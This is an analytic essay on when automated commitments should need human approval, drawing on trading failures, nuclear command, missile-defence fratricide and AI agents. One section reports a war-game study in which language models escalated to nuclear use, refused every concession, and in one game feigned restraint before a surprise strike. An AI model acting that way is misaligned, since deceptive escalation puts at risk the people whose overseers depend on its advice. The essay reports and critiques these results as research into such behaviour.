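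A broker gains by evading the rule, since checks take time and its customers want speed. Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. By one estimate, this "naked access" accounted for 38 per cent of daily trading in US shares. Other brokers refused to offer it because of the risk, but the SEC feared that competition would force them to. The freight brokers in the earlier model faced the same pressure to drop review. The SEC therefore required all brokers to run checks, accepting that this would slow trading and raise some costs. It also required brokers to control the checks themselves, with narrow exceptions, so that customers could not switch them off to trade faster.

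The number of disasters the rule has prevented is hard to estimate because orders that brokers block never become public. Adopting the rule was evidently not enough, since Knight's failure came more than a year after the first compliance date. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the requirements without considering what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned.

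The only human signature the rule still requires is the chief executive's yearly certification that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice the mistake. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for the chief executive to rely on. The yearly signature protected against bad controls no better than the foreclosure signers' oaths protected against bad affidavits.

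The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, far less than the $460 million Knight had already lost. The possible loss should have been a much stronger reason for care than a fine, but Knight had learned too little even from an earlier accident. When leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could fail in similar ways.

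### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending new ones. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. The US Market Access Rule does not explicitly require one, but the SEC criticised Knight for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

A kill switch doesn't slow trading until somebody uses it, so a firm gains little by doing without one. However, the firm may be tempted to wait too long before using it. Disconnecting turns customers away and may leave a set of trades unfinished, so the firm's engineers have a reason to look for a repair first.

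Knight's losses are good evidence that a firm needs a way to stop quickly, but only indirect evidence that kill switches work. A kill switch cannot undo trades already made, but at Knight's average rate of loss, a rule to disconnect after five minutes would have limited the damage to about $51 million. A switch that operates automatically when losses reach a set level would be better still. One of Knight's trading groups already had such a switch for some of its strategies, but the software that failed did not.

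### Pauses for everyone

The five-second pause in the E-mini stopped everyone from trading the contract. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the recovery. CME has an interest in saying so, but an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

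The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on that selling ending. This makes the pause a more plausible explanation. But this is only one case, and buyers might have returned at 2:45:33 even without the pause.

Each firm had a good reason to pause its own trading and check, but when many did so at once, the remaining sellers had almost nobody to sell to. A firm that pauses alone also loses business to those that keep trading. When every firm has to pause together, sellers wait too, and no firm loses business by taking time to think.

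A pause must cover every trading venue. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling shares under its own rules, but CME Group describes how orders went to other venues and the shares kept falling. One of them, the consulting company Accenture, traded at a cent. A firm may gain by trading elsewhere during a pause, so a single exchange can't solve the problem.

From June 2010, US exchanges therefore introduced a shared five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average price and lead to a pause if a share's price stays at the edge of its band. Market-wide pauses already existed, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them, so regulators lowered the threshold. The revised pauses stopped US share trading for 15 minutes on each of four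 days in March 2020.

Shared pauses have not prevented all disorder. On 24 August 2015, many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, sold at prices far from the value of those shares. Kirilenko and his co-authors argue that how a market reopens also matters, and recommend short pauses followed by an auction, so that traders submit their orders together and don't race to be first when trading resumes.

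### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A speed bump is a small delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The American exchange IEX holds them for 350 millionths of a second, partly by sending them through a long coil of cable. The delay helps because it gives IEX time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader can take them at the old prices. Delaying everybody equally would not alone change who wins a race, because an order 5 millionths of a second ahead would still be ahead. Other exchanges have proposed delaying traders who accept an offer but not market makers who want to cancel one.

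Traders cannot skip the delay on an exchange that has a speed bump, but they can go to a different exchange. Whether speed bumps improve markets overall is disputed, and Aquilina and his co-authors report that regulators do not broadly agree on how to respond to high-speed trading.

In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price instead of handling them one by one. All orders received within the same interval would count as simultaneous.

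This removes most of the advantage of speed in two ways. If one firm is 10 millionths of a second faster than the market maker, its lead matters only when news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of an interval, which happens about one time in 10,000. If several firms try to buy the market maker's 1,000 shares at the old price of £10.00, they must outbid each other in the auction. Their bids will push the price up to about £10.01, so the market maker will lose almost nothing.

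Batch auctions apply to everyone who trades on an exchange that uses them, so no firm can trade ahead of the others. Getting exchanges to adopt them is difficult, because the firms that win today's speed races have a strong incentive to defend the current system and could take their business to a rival exchange that still trades continuously.

Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. They calculated this from races under the existing rules, so the estimate measures the size of the problem but not how batch auctions would perform in practice. Many exchanges already open and close the day with an auction, so the technique is at least workable.

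### What agents outside an exchange could use

A tenth of a second is too short for a person to read a contract, but a market for slower deals could use a longer interval. For example, an online freight marketplace could collect acceptances for an hour and then choose among them by price and reputation. A broker that spent 40 minutes having someone review the contract would then compete on equal terms with one whose agent accepted immediately.

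A one-hour delay before each contract binds could also work. The first broker to accept would still win, but it could accept immediately and have a person check the contract during the hour, with a right to withdraw, so it would gain nothing by skipping the check. The marketplace would have to charge for withdrawals, because otherwise an agent could accept ten contracts to keep rivals away and then drop nine.

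Both designs need an operator that can set the rules for everyone. Exchanges have one, but two agents negotiating by email do not. A marketplace might also lose impatient customers to a faster competitor, as orders left the New York Stock Exchange when it slowed down.

Securities are also unusually easy to check. All shares of the same class are identical and have a public price, so a simple program can reject a bid at twice that price. A five-year office lease has no such price, and its worst term might be a repair clause. A cap on total spending would still work for the lease, but checking it for obvious errors would require a person's or an AI's judgement.

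Exchanges can cancel trades because their members have agreed to rules that allow it. An operator without clear authority may not be able to. The cryptocurrency exchange Quoine reversed its trades with B2C2 and lost in court. Cancelling also gets harder once a party has acted on a deal. An exchange can return money and shares to their owners, but cancelling a shipping contract would not undo a delivery already made to the wrong city.

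Traders can usually get out of a mistaken trade by making the opposite one. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, and it lost roughly 7 per cent of that. A company whose agent signs the wrong lease may find nobody willing to take it over, and one whose agent has carried out a threat has no position to sell. Automated trading is therefore good evidence that limits can replace approval when each commitment is small, standard and easy to offset, but much weaker evidence about commitments that a company cannot easily reverse.

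### AI agents with brokerage accounts

LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes a service from the US broker Robinhood that lets ordinary investors connect another company's AI agent to an "agentic" account, where it can trade stocks for them.

US regulators had begun to discuss such agents before this. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) includes new material on generative AI. The risks FINRA lists for agents include acting "without human validation and approval" and exceeding the authority that the user intended to give. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by the FINRA executive Ruppert, describes "trade execution agents" as one of the types that brokers are beginning to explore, with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert creates no new requirements in the article but reminds brokers that existing rules still apply when they use AI.

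Those rules were written for brokers and their own systems, and it is less clear who is responsible when a customer uses an agent made by someone else. In June 2026, eight Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman about this. Their letter, *Request for Information re Agentic Trading* (Foster and Sherman, 2026), asks whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as limits on funding and order size, or procedures for approving trades. It also asks whether a broker's duties change when the customer chooses the agent, and what liability the agent's developer bears. According to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), they also want to know whether Congress needs to pass new laws.

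Requiring approval of each trade would be more practical for these customers than for a high-frequency trader. Someone who invests a few hundred dollars a month can't compete with traders who act in millionths of a second, with or without an agent. If they take ten minutes to approve a purchase, the price may move a little, but it could move in their favour as easily as against them.

Standing offers are an exception. If an agent has offered shares at £10.00 and good news makes them worth more, a faster trader will buy them while the agent waits for permission to withdraw the offer. In the London races, traders outside the six leading firms had posted about 58 per cent of the offers that others took. An investor could sensibly require approval before the agent makes an offer, but should let it cancel one without asking.

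## Nuclear launch and missile defence: approval in minutes or seconds

Nobody can call back a long-range nuclear missile after launch, whereas a trading firm can usually sell what its programs bought by mistake. The order to launch is therefore an irrevocable commitment, and the person who gives it may have only minutes to decide. The threat to launch must also be credible, because its purpose is to avoid ever having to carry it out, and a leader who might hesitate makes it less credible.

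### Half an hour from launch to impact

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The details of the American response are secret, and published reconstructions differ by a few minutes, but most run roughly as follows.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. |
| 1 to 4 | Officers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, check that the sensors are working and judge whether the attack is real. |
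| 4 to 8 | Commanders hold a conference call and get the president on the line. |
| 8 to 14 | The president hears a summary of the attack and the options, and decides. |
| 14 to 20 | The order goes out, crews check its codes, and missiles leave their silos. |
| 25 to 30 | The first warheads arrive. |

The president has perhaps six minutes to decide in this sequence, or ten in more generous versions. Ronald Reagan later complained about having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which might leave no time for a decision.

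Only the president can order a launch, and nobody else has to agree. The codes prove that the order is genuine, and the two members of a launch crew must act together. These steps protect against an impostor or a rogue officer, but not against a bad decision by the president.

The deadline comes mostly from the land-based missiles. Their silos are in known places, so a president who waits may lose them. Submarines at sea can fire hours or days later, so a president who could accept losing the silos would have far longer to think. The six-minute limit therefore results partly from a choice to keep the option of launching before the enemy's warheads land. Whether to keep that option is disputed. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* treats speed as central to deterrence and opposes any change that might weaken it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear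 Balance of Terror* (2026) calls on nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

### June 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, screens at US Strategic Air Command headquarters showed two incoming missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific.

The duty officers were suspicious because the numbers on the screens changed without any sensible pattern, and screens in different command centres disagreed. They asked NORAD, whose satellites and radars had detected nothing. The bomber crews shut down their engines. The same thing happened three days later.

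Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a computer that relayed NORAD's warnings. The computer constantly sent test messages listing zero attacking missiles to confirm that the line was working. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD later changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added checks for garbled data.

The officers' doubts were useful because the officers could check the screens against another source. The fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so phoning the people who watched the sensors was enough to expose it. It also helped that the first responses were reversible, since a bomber with its engines running can stay on the ground.

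The officers also had plenty of practice. A Senate investigation found that the warning system had called people together to assess a possible threat about 3,700 times in the 18 months to June 1980, or nearly seven times a day. Almost all of these were routine, which could have caused the same approval fatigue as permission prompts. But the officers had a procedure for checking each warning, and rightly expected most to involve no real threat.

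### September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm.

He said afterwards that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that staff who examined the satellite's images could not see a missile. But he also said he had thought the odds were about even. Ground radars later found nothing, and investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

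Petrov was one step in a chain that led to the country's leaders, and was not being asked to approve a launch himself. He stopped a false warning from reaching frightened leaders who would have had a few minutes to judge it, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Some specialists doubt that the leaders would have launched without confirmation from radar, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a war goes further than the evidence.

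The warning system had no way to use Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm, which was that it showed only five missiles. A programmer could have added a rule to ignore attacks by five missiles or fewer, but an enemy who learned of the rule could send five. Petrov could apply the same reasoning once, when it made sense, without announcing it beforehand. He had also worked on the system as an engineer and knew its weaknesses. He believed that an ordinary duty officer would have reported an attack.

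### Why a second sensor matters so much

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that most serious alarms will be false, even from a very good warning system. As an invented example, suppose a real attack comes once a century and the satellites raise a serious false alarm every two years. Only one in 51 serious alarms would then be real. A machine that retaliated on satellite alarms alone would start 50 wars by mistake for each real attack it answered.

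Now suppose that radar must confirm the attack, never misses a real one, and wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand. A false alarm then gets past both sensors once in 2,000 years, so about 95 per cent of confirmed alarms are real. Radar confirmation helps more than any plausible improvement in an officer's judgement. But it depends on the sensors failing independently, and it takes time because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. An approval delay is much more useful if new evidence arrives during it.

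### Automatic retaliation as a commitment

Once the enemy's warheads have landed, firing back saves nobody, so a surviving leader might decide against it, just as a manager asked to cut off a late supplier might relent. The leader might also be dead. An attacker could hope for either outcome, and a machine that retaliates by itself removes both hopes. A driver in the game of Chicken who throws away the steering wheel is using the same logic.

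Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control.

The extra credibility may add little deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a strike that went unanswered and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. The attacker should expect to lose by striking whenever the chance of retaliation is above about 1 per cent. A president who is 80 per cent likely to retaliate therefore deters this attacker as well as a machine that is certain to. Requiring human approval weakens deterrence only if the attacker believes it could kill everyone with launch authority, or cut them off from their forces, and so bring the chance of retaliation close to zero. Submarines, spare command posts and a clear line of succession reduce that danger without handing the decision to a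 machine.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partial version of such a machine. The system, called Perimeter and nicknamed the "dead hand", went on duty in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who had worked on nuclear command systems. By his account it operated in stages:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave permission in advance.
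2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shock waves, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff in Moscow.
4. If there had been explosions and Moscow was silent, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decided to act, they launched special rockets that flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below.

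In this version, people still act at the first and last steps. It resembles an advance mandate with a second approval at the end, although that approval comes from junior officers who have just lost contact with the outside world. Yarynich said that the Soviet leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Some other former officials described a system that needed no human action once it was switched on. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was operational, but outsiders do not know how it works today or whether the bunker crew still has a choice.

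Perimeter did not become widely known in the West until 1993, and a secret system can't deter anyone. Yarynich argued that it instead reassured the Soviet leaders. If they were sure that somebody would retaliate even after their deaths, they could wait to see whether any warheads landed rather than launch on an uncertain warning. On this view, an automatic system for the worst case gave people more time in every other case. The argument is reasonable as long as the system stays off in peacetime and its sensors can't mistake an earthquake or an industrial accident for an attack.

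### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, suggested that the United States adopt a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose among responses decided in advance, and direct the forces. The American command system dates from the Cold War, when Soviet missiles had a long way to fly. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, they wrote, may leave the president too little time to make a considered decision and transmit it.

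The president would in effect authorise nuclear war in advance. A system meant to respond in time would have to act on warning of an attack, whereas Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, waited for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else.

The reaction was mostly hostile. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described the plan as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button and noted its eerie similarities to the Soviet system. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that an American dead hand should remain a "dead issue". Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said he strongly favoured military AI but drew the line at nuclear command and control.

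Lowther and McGiffin are right that the time available may shrink, but a faster decision is only one remedy. Submarines already solve much of the problem, because they don't have to fire before the enemy's warheads land. A system trained on data would also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so it would have to learn from simulations, whose designers might not anticipate a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. A shorter warning also makes it less likely that a second sensor can confirm the attack, so the system would have the least evidence when it was acting fastest.

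### What nuclear states have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. The official Chinese summary repeated the point, *Dawn* reported.

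Other nuclear states have said similar things. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) |
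| China | Human control of "all relevant weapons systems" (November 2025) |
| United Kingdom | Human political control at all times (2022) |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022, recalled in 2026) |
| India | Decisions will remain under human control (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

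The fact sheet lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. This may mean that officers have standing orders rather than that a computer decides. North Korea has more reason than most nuclear states to make such a commitment, because its arsenal is small and an enemy might hope to kill its single leader.

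The other pledges differ in what they cover. The American and French versions cover "informing" decisions as well as executing them, so they apply to the warning and advice that reach the president. The US Congress made a narrower statement in the defence act for 2025, saying that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" after the president has decided to use nuclear weapons. This covers how people carry out the order, but not how the president came to give it.

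China's position has become less specific. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that China's 2025 white paper went back to the term "relevant" weapons after the 2024 statement had named nuclear ones. Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. The objection has some basis, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also finds no shared understanding of what human control means.

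The newest promise is vaguer, but it would cover conventional war as well as nuclear. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Someone who just watches a screen is "involved" too. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. According to CBS News, the two leaders had also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, where such questions could be settled.

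None of this is a treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally committed themselves. Arms control more broadly is also in poor shape. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and a conference on the Nonproliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document.

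### A promise that outsiders can hardly check

Verifying that a person has to approve a launch is harder than counting silos by satellite or warheads by inspection. The approval requirement depends on software and procedures inside a command system that every state keeps secret, because an enemy who understood it could plan to disable it. Saalman finds that the United States and China differ so much in openness that it is difficult to tell at which stages human control applies.

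Even if a state allowed inspections, they would not prove that a launch requires human approval. Officers could demonstrate a procedure that needs two people and their keys, then install different software after the inspectors left. The state would also have to show that there was no other way to launch. Inspectors could not tell from the procedure whether the person giving final approval would ever refuse.

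A state may still want to keep the promise when its rivals do not, because a mistaken launch would bring a real counterattack on it within the hour. In the freight brokers' terms, the harm *h* is far greater than anything a state could gain by being faster, and a broker in that position does better to keep human review whatever its rival does. Submarines strengthen the case for human review, since a state that can still retaliate tomorrow loses little by taking ten more minutes today. If a rival has automated its own retaliation, a false launch becomes more dangerous, so the state has more reason to be careful.

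Leaders also have a selfish motive to keep their pledges, since few would want a system that could start a war without them or that a hacker or disloyal officer could trigger. These reasons make the pledges more believable than the lack of inspection suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states impose limits on themselves, because an international agreement would be hard to verify.

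The reasoning is weaker for a state with few missiles and no submarines, which might lose everything in a first strike. It is also weaker in a crisis, when a leader who believes an attack is minutes away may think that waiting for human approval will lose the war.

### Advice from a machine

A person can give the order and still have little influence over the decision. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and AI could change how they verify and present warnings. The Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure will get a machine-generated list of responses that omits more creative options, and that they will trust it too much. It suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation.

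Payne's study gives some idea of what the options might be. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both models chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them more severe than the model had intended. The other side saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

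At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. In 76 per cent, at least one threatened a strategic strike. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and accidents escalated two lesser attacks by GPT-5.2 into it. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear actions.

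Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender. No model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing. An adviser with this habit would be dangerous, and human approval might not correct the problem, because a president who chooses freely among four attacks may never hear a serious case for a concession.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, and 12 had a deadline, when the side that was behind would lose. GPT-5.2's behaviour differed most between the two types. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline it used them every time and won six of eight. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On the 19th, just after its opponent had predicted a conventional response, it launched a large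 nuclear attack, which an accident then turned into a total one.

Someone who had tested this model only without time pressure would have judged it cautious. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario, which seems right for any agent that advises on threats.

The results are much weaker evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. There were only twenty-one games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. The deadlines limited the number of turns rather than the models' time to think, so the results are not direct evidence about decisions made in six minutes.

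The scoring is a bigger problem, because it gave a model that was simply trying to win a good reason to escalate. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap in severity, and a side that gained enough territory won. Payne takes the results as a sign that the models do not share the human taboo against nuclear weapons, but the results may partly show that the models understood the scoring. No people played the same games for comparison, though an earlier study that Payne cites, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. All three models that Payne tested are now out of date.

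### Missile defence

The operators of a battery that shoots down incoming missiles have even less time to decide than a president. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has a mode in which its operators must order each shot, and an automatic mode in which it fires unless they stop it within seconds.

The case for letting a machine act is nevertheless stronger for missile defence than for nuclear retaliation, because shooting down a missile directly saves lives, which can outweigh the risk of a mistake. Retaliation has no such benefit. Suppose a missile would kill 20 soldiers, and the only risk of firing is that the target is really a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. Firing then leads to fewer deaths on average than holding fire if the chance that the target is a missile is above 2 in 22, or about 9 per cent.

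MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how Patriot missile systems mistook two friendly aircraft for enemy missiles during the 2003 Iraq war. In late March, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

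The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their self-defence rules for a missile that homes in on radar. Their training had focused much more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that the Tornado reportedly carried an identification beacon that could not communicate with the Patriot, and had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft.

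Commanders responded by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to make them ready before they could fire. White was killed anyway. According to Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes on autonomous weapons, screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready without realising that this was the last human step before firing. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it fired.

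### What the reviews found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered the Patriot a substantial success because it apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. But the board also found that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The Patriot was poor at identifying friendly aircraft and could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the board, which was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

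The designers built the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which people would be too slow. In Iraq it encountered few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions past about 60 Patriot units, so the board estimated that the system had millions of chances to misidentify one. Even a tiny error rate was bound to result in deaths. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear warnings. The right amount of automation therefore depends on the number of real threats, which can change from one war to the next.

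The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, a figure consistent with two mistaken engagements and nine successful ones. It recommended giving operators real supervisory control and reconsidering how much expertise they need. Having seconds to veto an engagement is of little use to operators who have learned to follow the machine, because doubting the machine takes knowledge they must already have when the warning appears. Petrov had that knowledge because he had helped to build the system he was watching. An army that wants its Patriot crews to have similar knowledge has to train them for much longer and keep them in the job.

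## Which commitments could be reserved for people

A person who can concentrate for five hours a day and spends ten minutes on each commitment can review 30 a day. If a company's agents make 10,000 commitments a day, that is 0.3 per cent of them, and reviewing them all would take about 333 people. Any class of commitments the company reserves for human approval therefore has to be small.

The number of commitments reserved for people has to be smaller still if approvals are to be quick. Suppose requests arrive at random and each takes exactly ten minutes. A reviewer who receives 15 a day gets to each one after about five minutes on average, but a reviewer who receives 27 takes about 45 minutes. Keeping the delay short therefore means paying reviewers to be idle for part of the day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient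 Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how large a commitment must be to justify human review. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, each review costs $10. If 1 per cent of commitments are bad and the reviewer stops 60 per cent of those, reviewing saves money only when a bad commitment loses more than about $1,700 on average. With the 13.6 per cent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, that threshold rises to about $7,400.

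### Five tests

The cases so far suggest five questions to ask about a type of commitment:

- Is it irrevocable and large? Knight Capital could sell the shares its software had bought by mistake, but nobody can recall a missile.
- Is it rare? The US Senate can debate a treaty for weeks, whereas Jeffrey Stephan had about 400 documents a day to sign.
- Can it wait without losing its value? An extra day hardly affects a supply contract that took 11 days to negotiate, but it would ruin a high-speed share trade.
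- Can the reviewer judge it? In Anthropic's staff market, an employee could have spotted a duplicate snowboard but not a poor price for a bike.
- Can others verify that a person approved it? A signed contract is fairly good evidence. For a nuclear launch procedure, inspectors have almost nothing to go on.

Some of these questions matter more than others. If a commitment is small or easy to undo, human approval is hardly worth requiring, whatever the answers to the other questions. Verification matters mostly when the approval rule has to influence someone else, such as a rival that will keep its own rule only if others keep theirs. A company that only wants protection from its agent's mistakes can do without verification.

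| Commitment | Irrevocable and large? | Rare? | Can it wait? | Can a person judge it? | Can others verify approval? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine purchase | No | No | Sometimes | Mostly | Yes | Advance mandate |
| Major contract | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, with advice | Yes | Reserve |
| Threat | Often | Yes, if defined narrowly | Usually | Fairly well | Partly | Reserve |
| Concession under threat | Often | Yes | The other side decides | Poorly, under pressure | Partly | Reserve, with a policy agreed beforehand |
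| Commitment binding successor systems | Yes | Yes | Nearly always | Poorly | Partly | Reserve, with an expiry date |
| Agreement between states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with advice | Yes | Reserve |
| Urgent defensive action | Sometimes | Varies | No | Rarely in time | Hardly | Advance limits, but reserve retaliation |

### Purchases and contracts

Routine purchases are too small and too numerous for individual approval, so an advance mandate suits them better. But the software must check the mandate at the moment of purchase. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a manager authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises partway through the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and lowers it. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit.

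People will disagree about which commitments are "routine". A $500 purchase is trivial for a hospital but serious for a student. IMDA suggests letting users set their own approval thresholds on top of the organisation's.

A major contract, such as a five-year office lease, does well on every test. The manager who signs it knows whether the company needs the office, and a lawyer or an AI can point out a bad repair clause. An automated reviewer can't consent for the company, which is a good reason to have a person approve a handful of leases a year, though some companies will argue, as automated reviewers improve, that the manager adds only delay.

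### Threats and concessions

Threats are hard to define for this purpose. An electricity company threatens to cut off every customer who doesn't pay, and nobody would want a director to approve each reminder letter. It would be more workable to require human approval only for threats that, if carried out, would also hurt the party making them or would harm outsiders. These should be rare, and a delay mostly benefits the target. An approver can ask whether the company would want to carry out the threat.

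People who care mainly about deterrence will object to requiring a second approval before the agent carries out a threat. For companies, the extra check seems worth having, because courts already deter much of what a company might want to deter on its own.

Concessions under threat are hard to delay for human approval, because the person making the threat sets the deadline. They should still be reserved for people, because a company is more likely to be threatened if its agent can concede within seconds. The company should decide its policy beforehand and require two people to approve any exception.

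People disagree about whether to allow any exceptions. Suppose criminals have locked a hospital's patient records. A rule against ever paying a ransom would discourage future attacks most, but patients might die while staff rebuild the records. If an approver can make an exception to protect patients, criminals will learn that hospitals pay.

### Successors, states and emergencies

A company might have its purchasing agent bind every later version of itself to buy from one supplier for ten years. Such a commitment is large and rare, and it can nearly always wait for human approval. But the approver can't know what the later versions will be able to do or whom they will deal with.

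The remedy is a shorter commitment. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested that agents could periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. A promise that binds successors could likewise expire each year unless somebody renews it. The supplier would then offer a smaller discount, because it could rely on only one year of orders. DiGiovanni's surrogate goals are a reason to be less strict, since a delay could do harm if an agent has to adopt them early. But somebody would have to decide which changes count as harmless, and that decision is also a good candidate for human approval.

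Agreements between states already go to people for ratification, and few would want to change that for a peace treaty. Whether people should have to approve technical arrangements is more debatable. Two countries' agents might agree every hour on how much electricity to send across the border, and no parliament could approve each exchange. A treaty could set the limits and leave the hourly figures to the agents.

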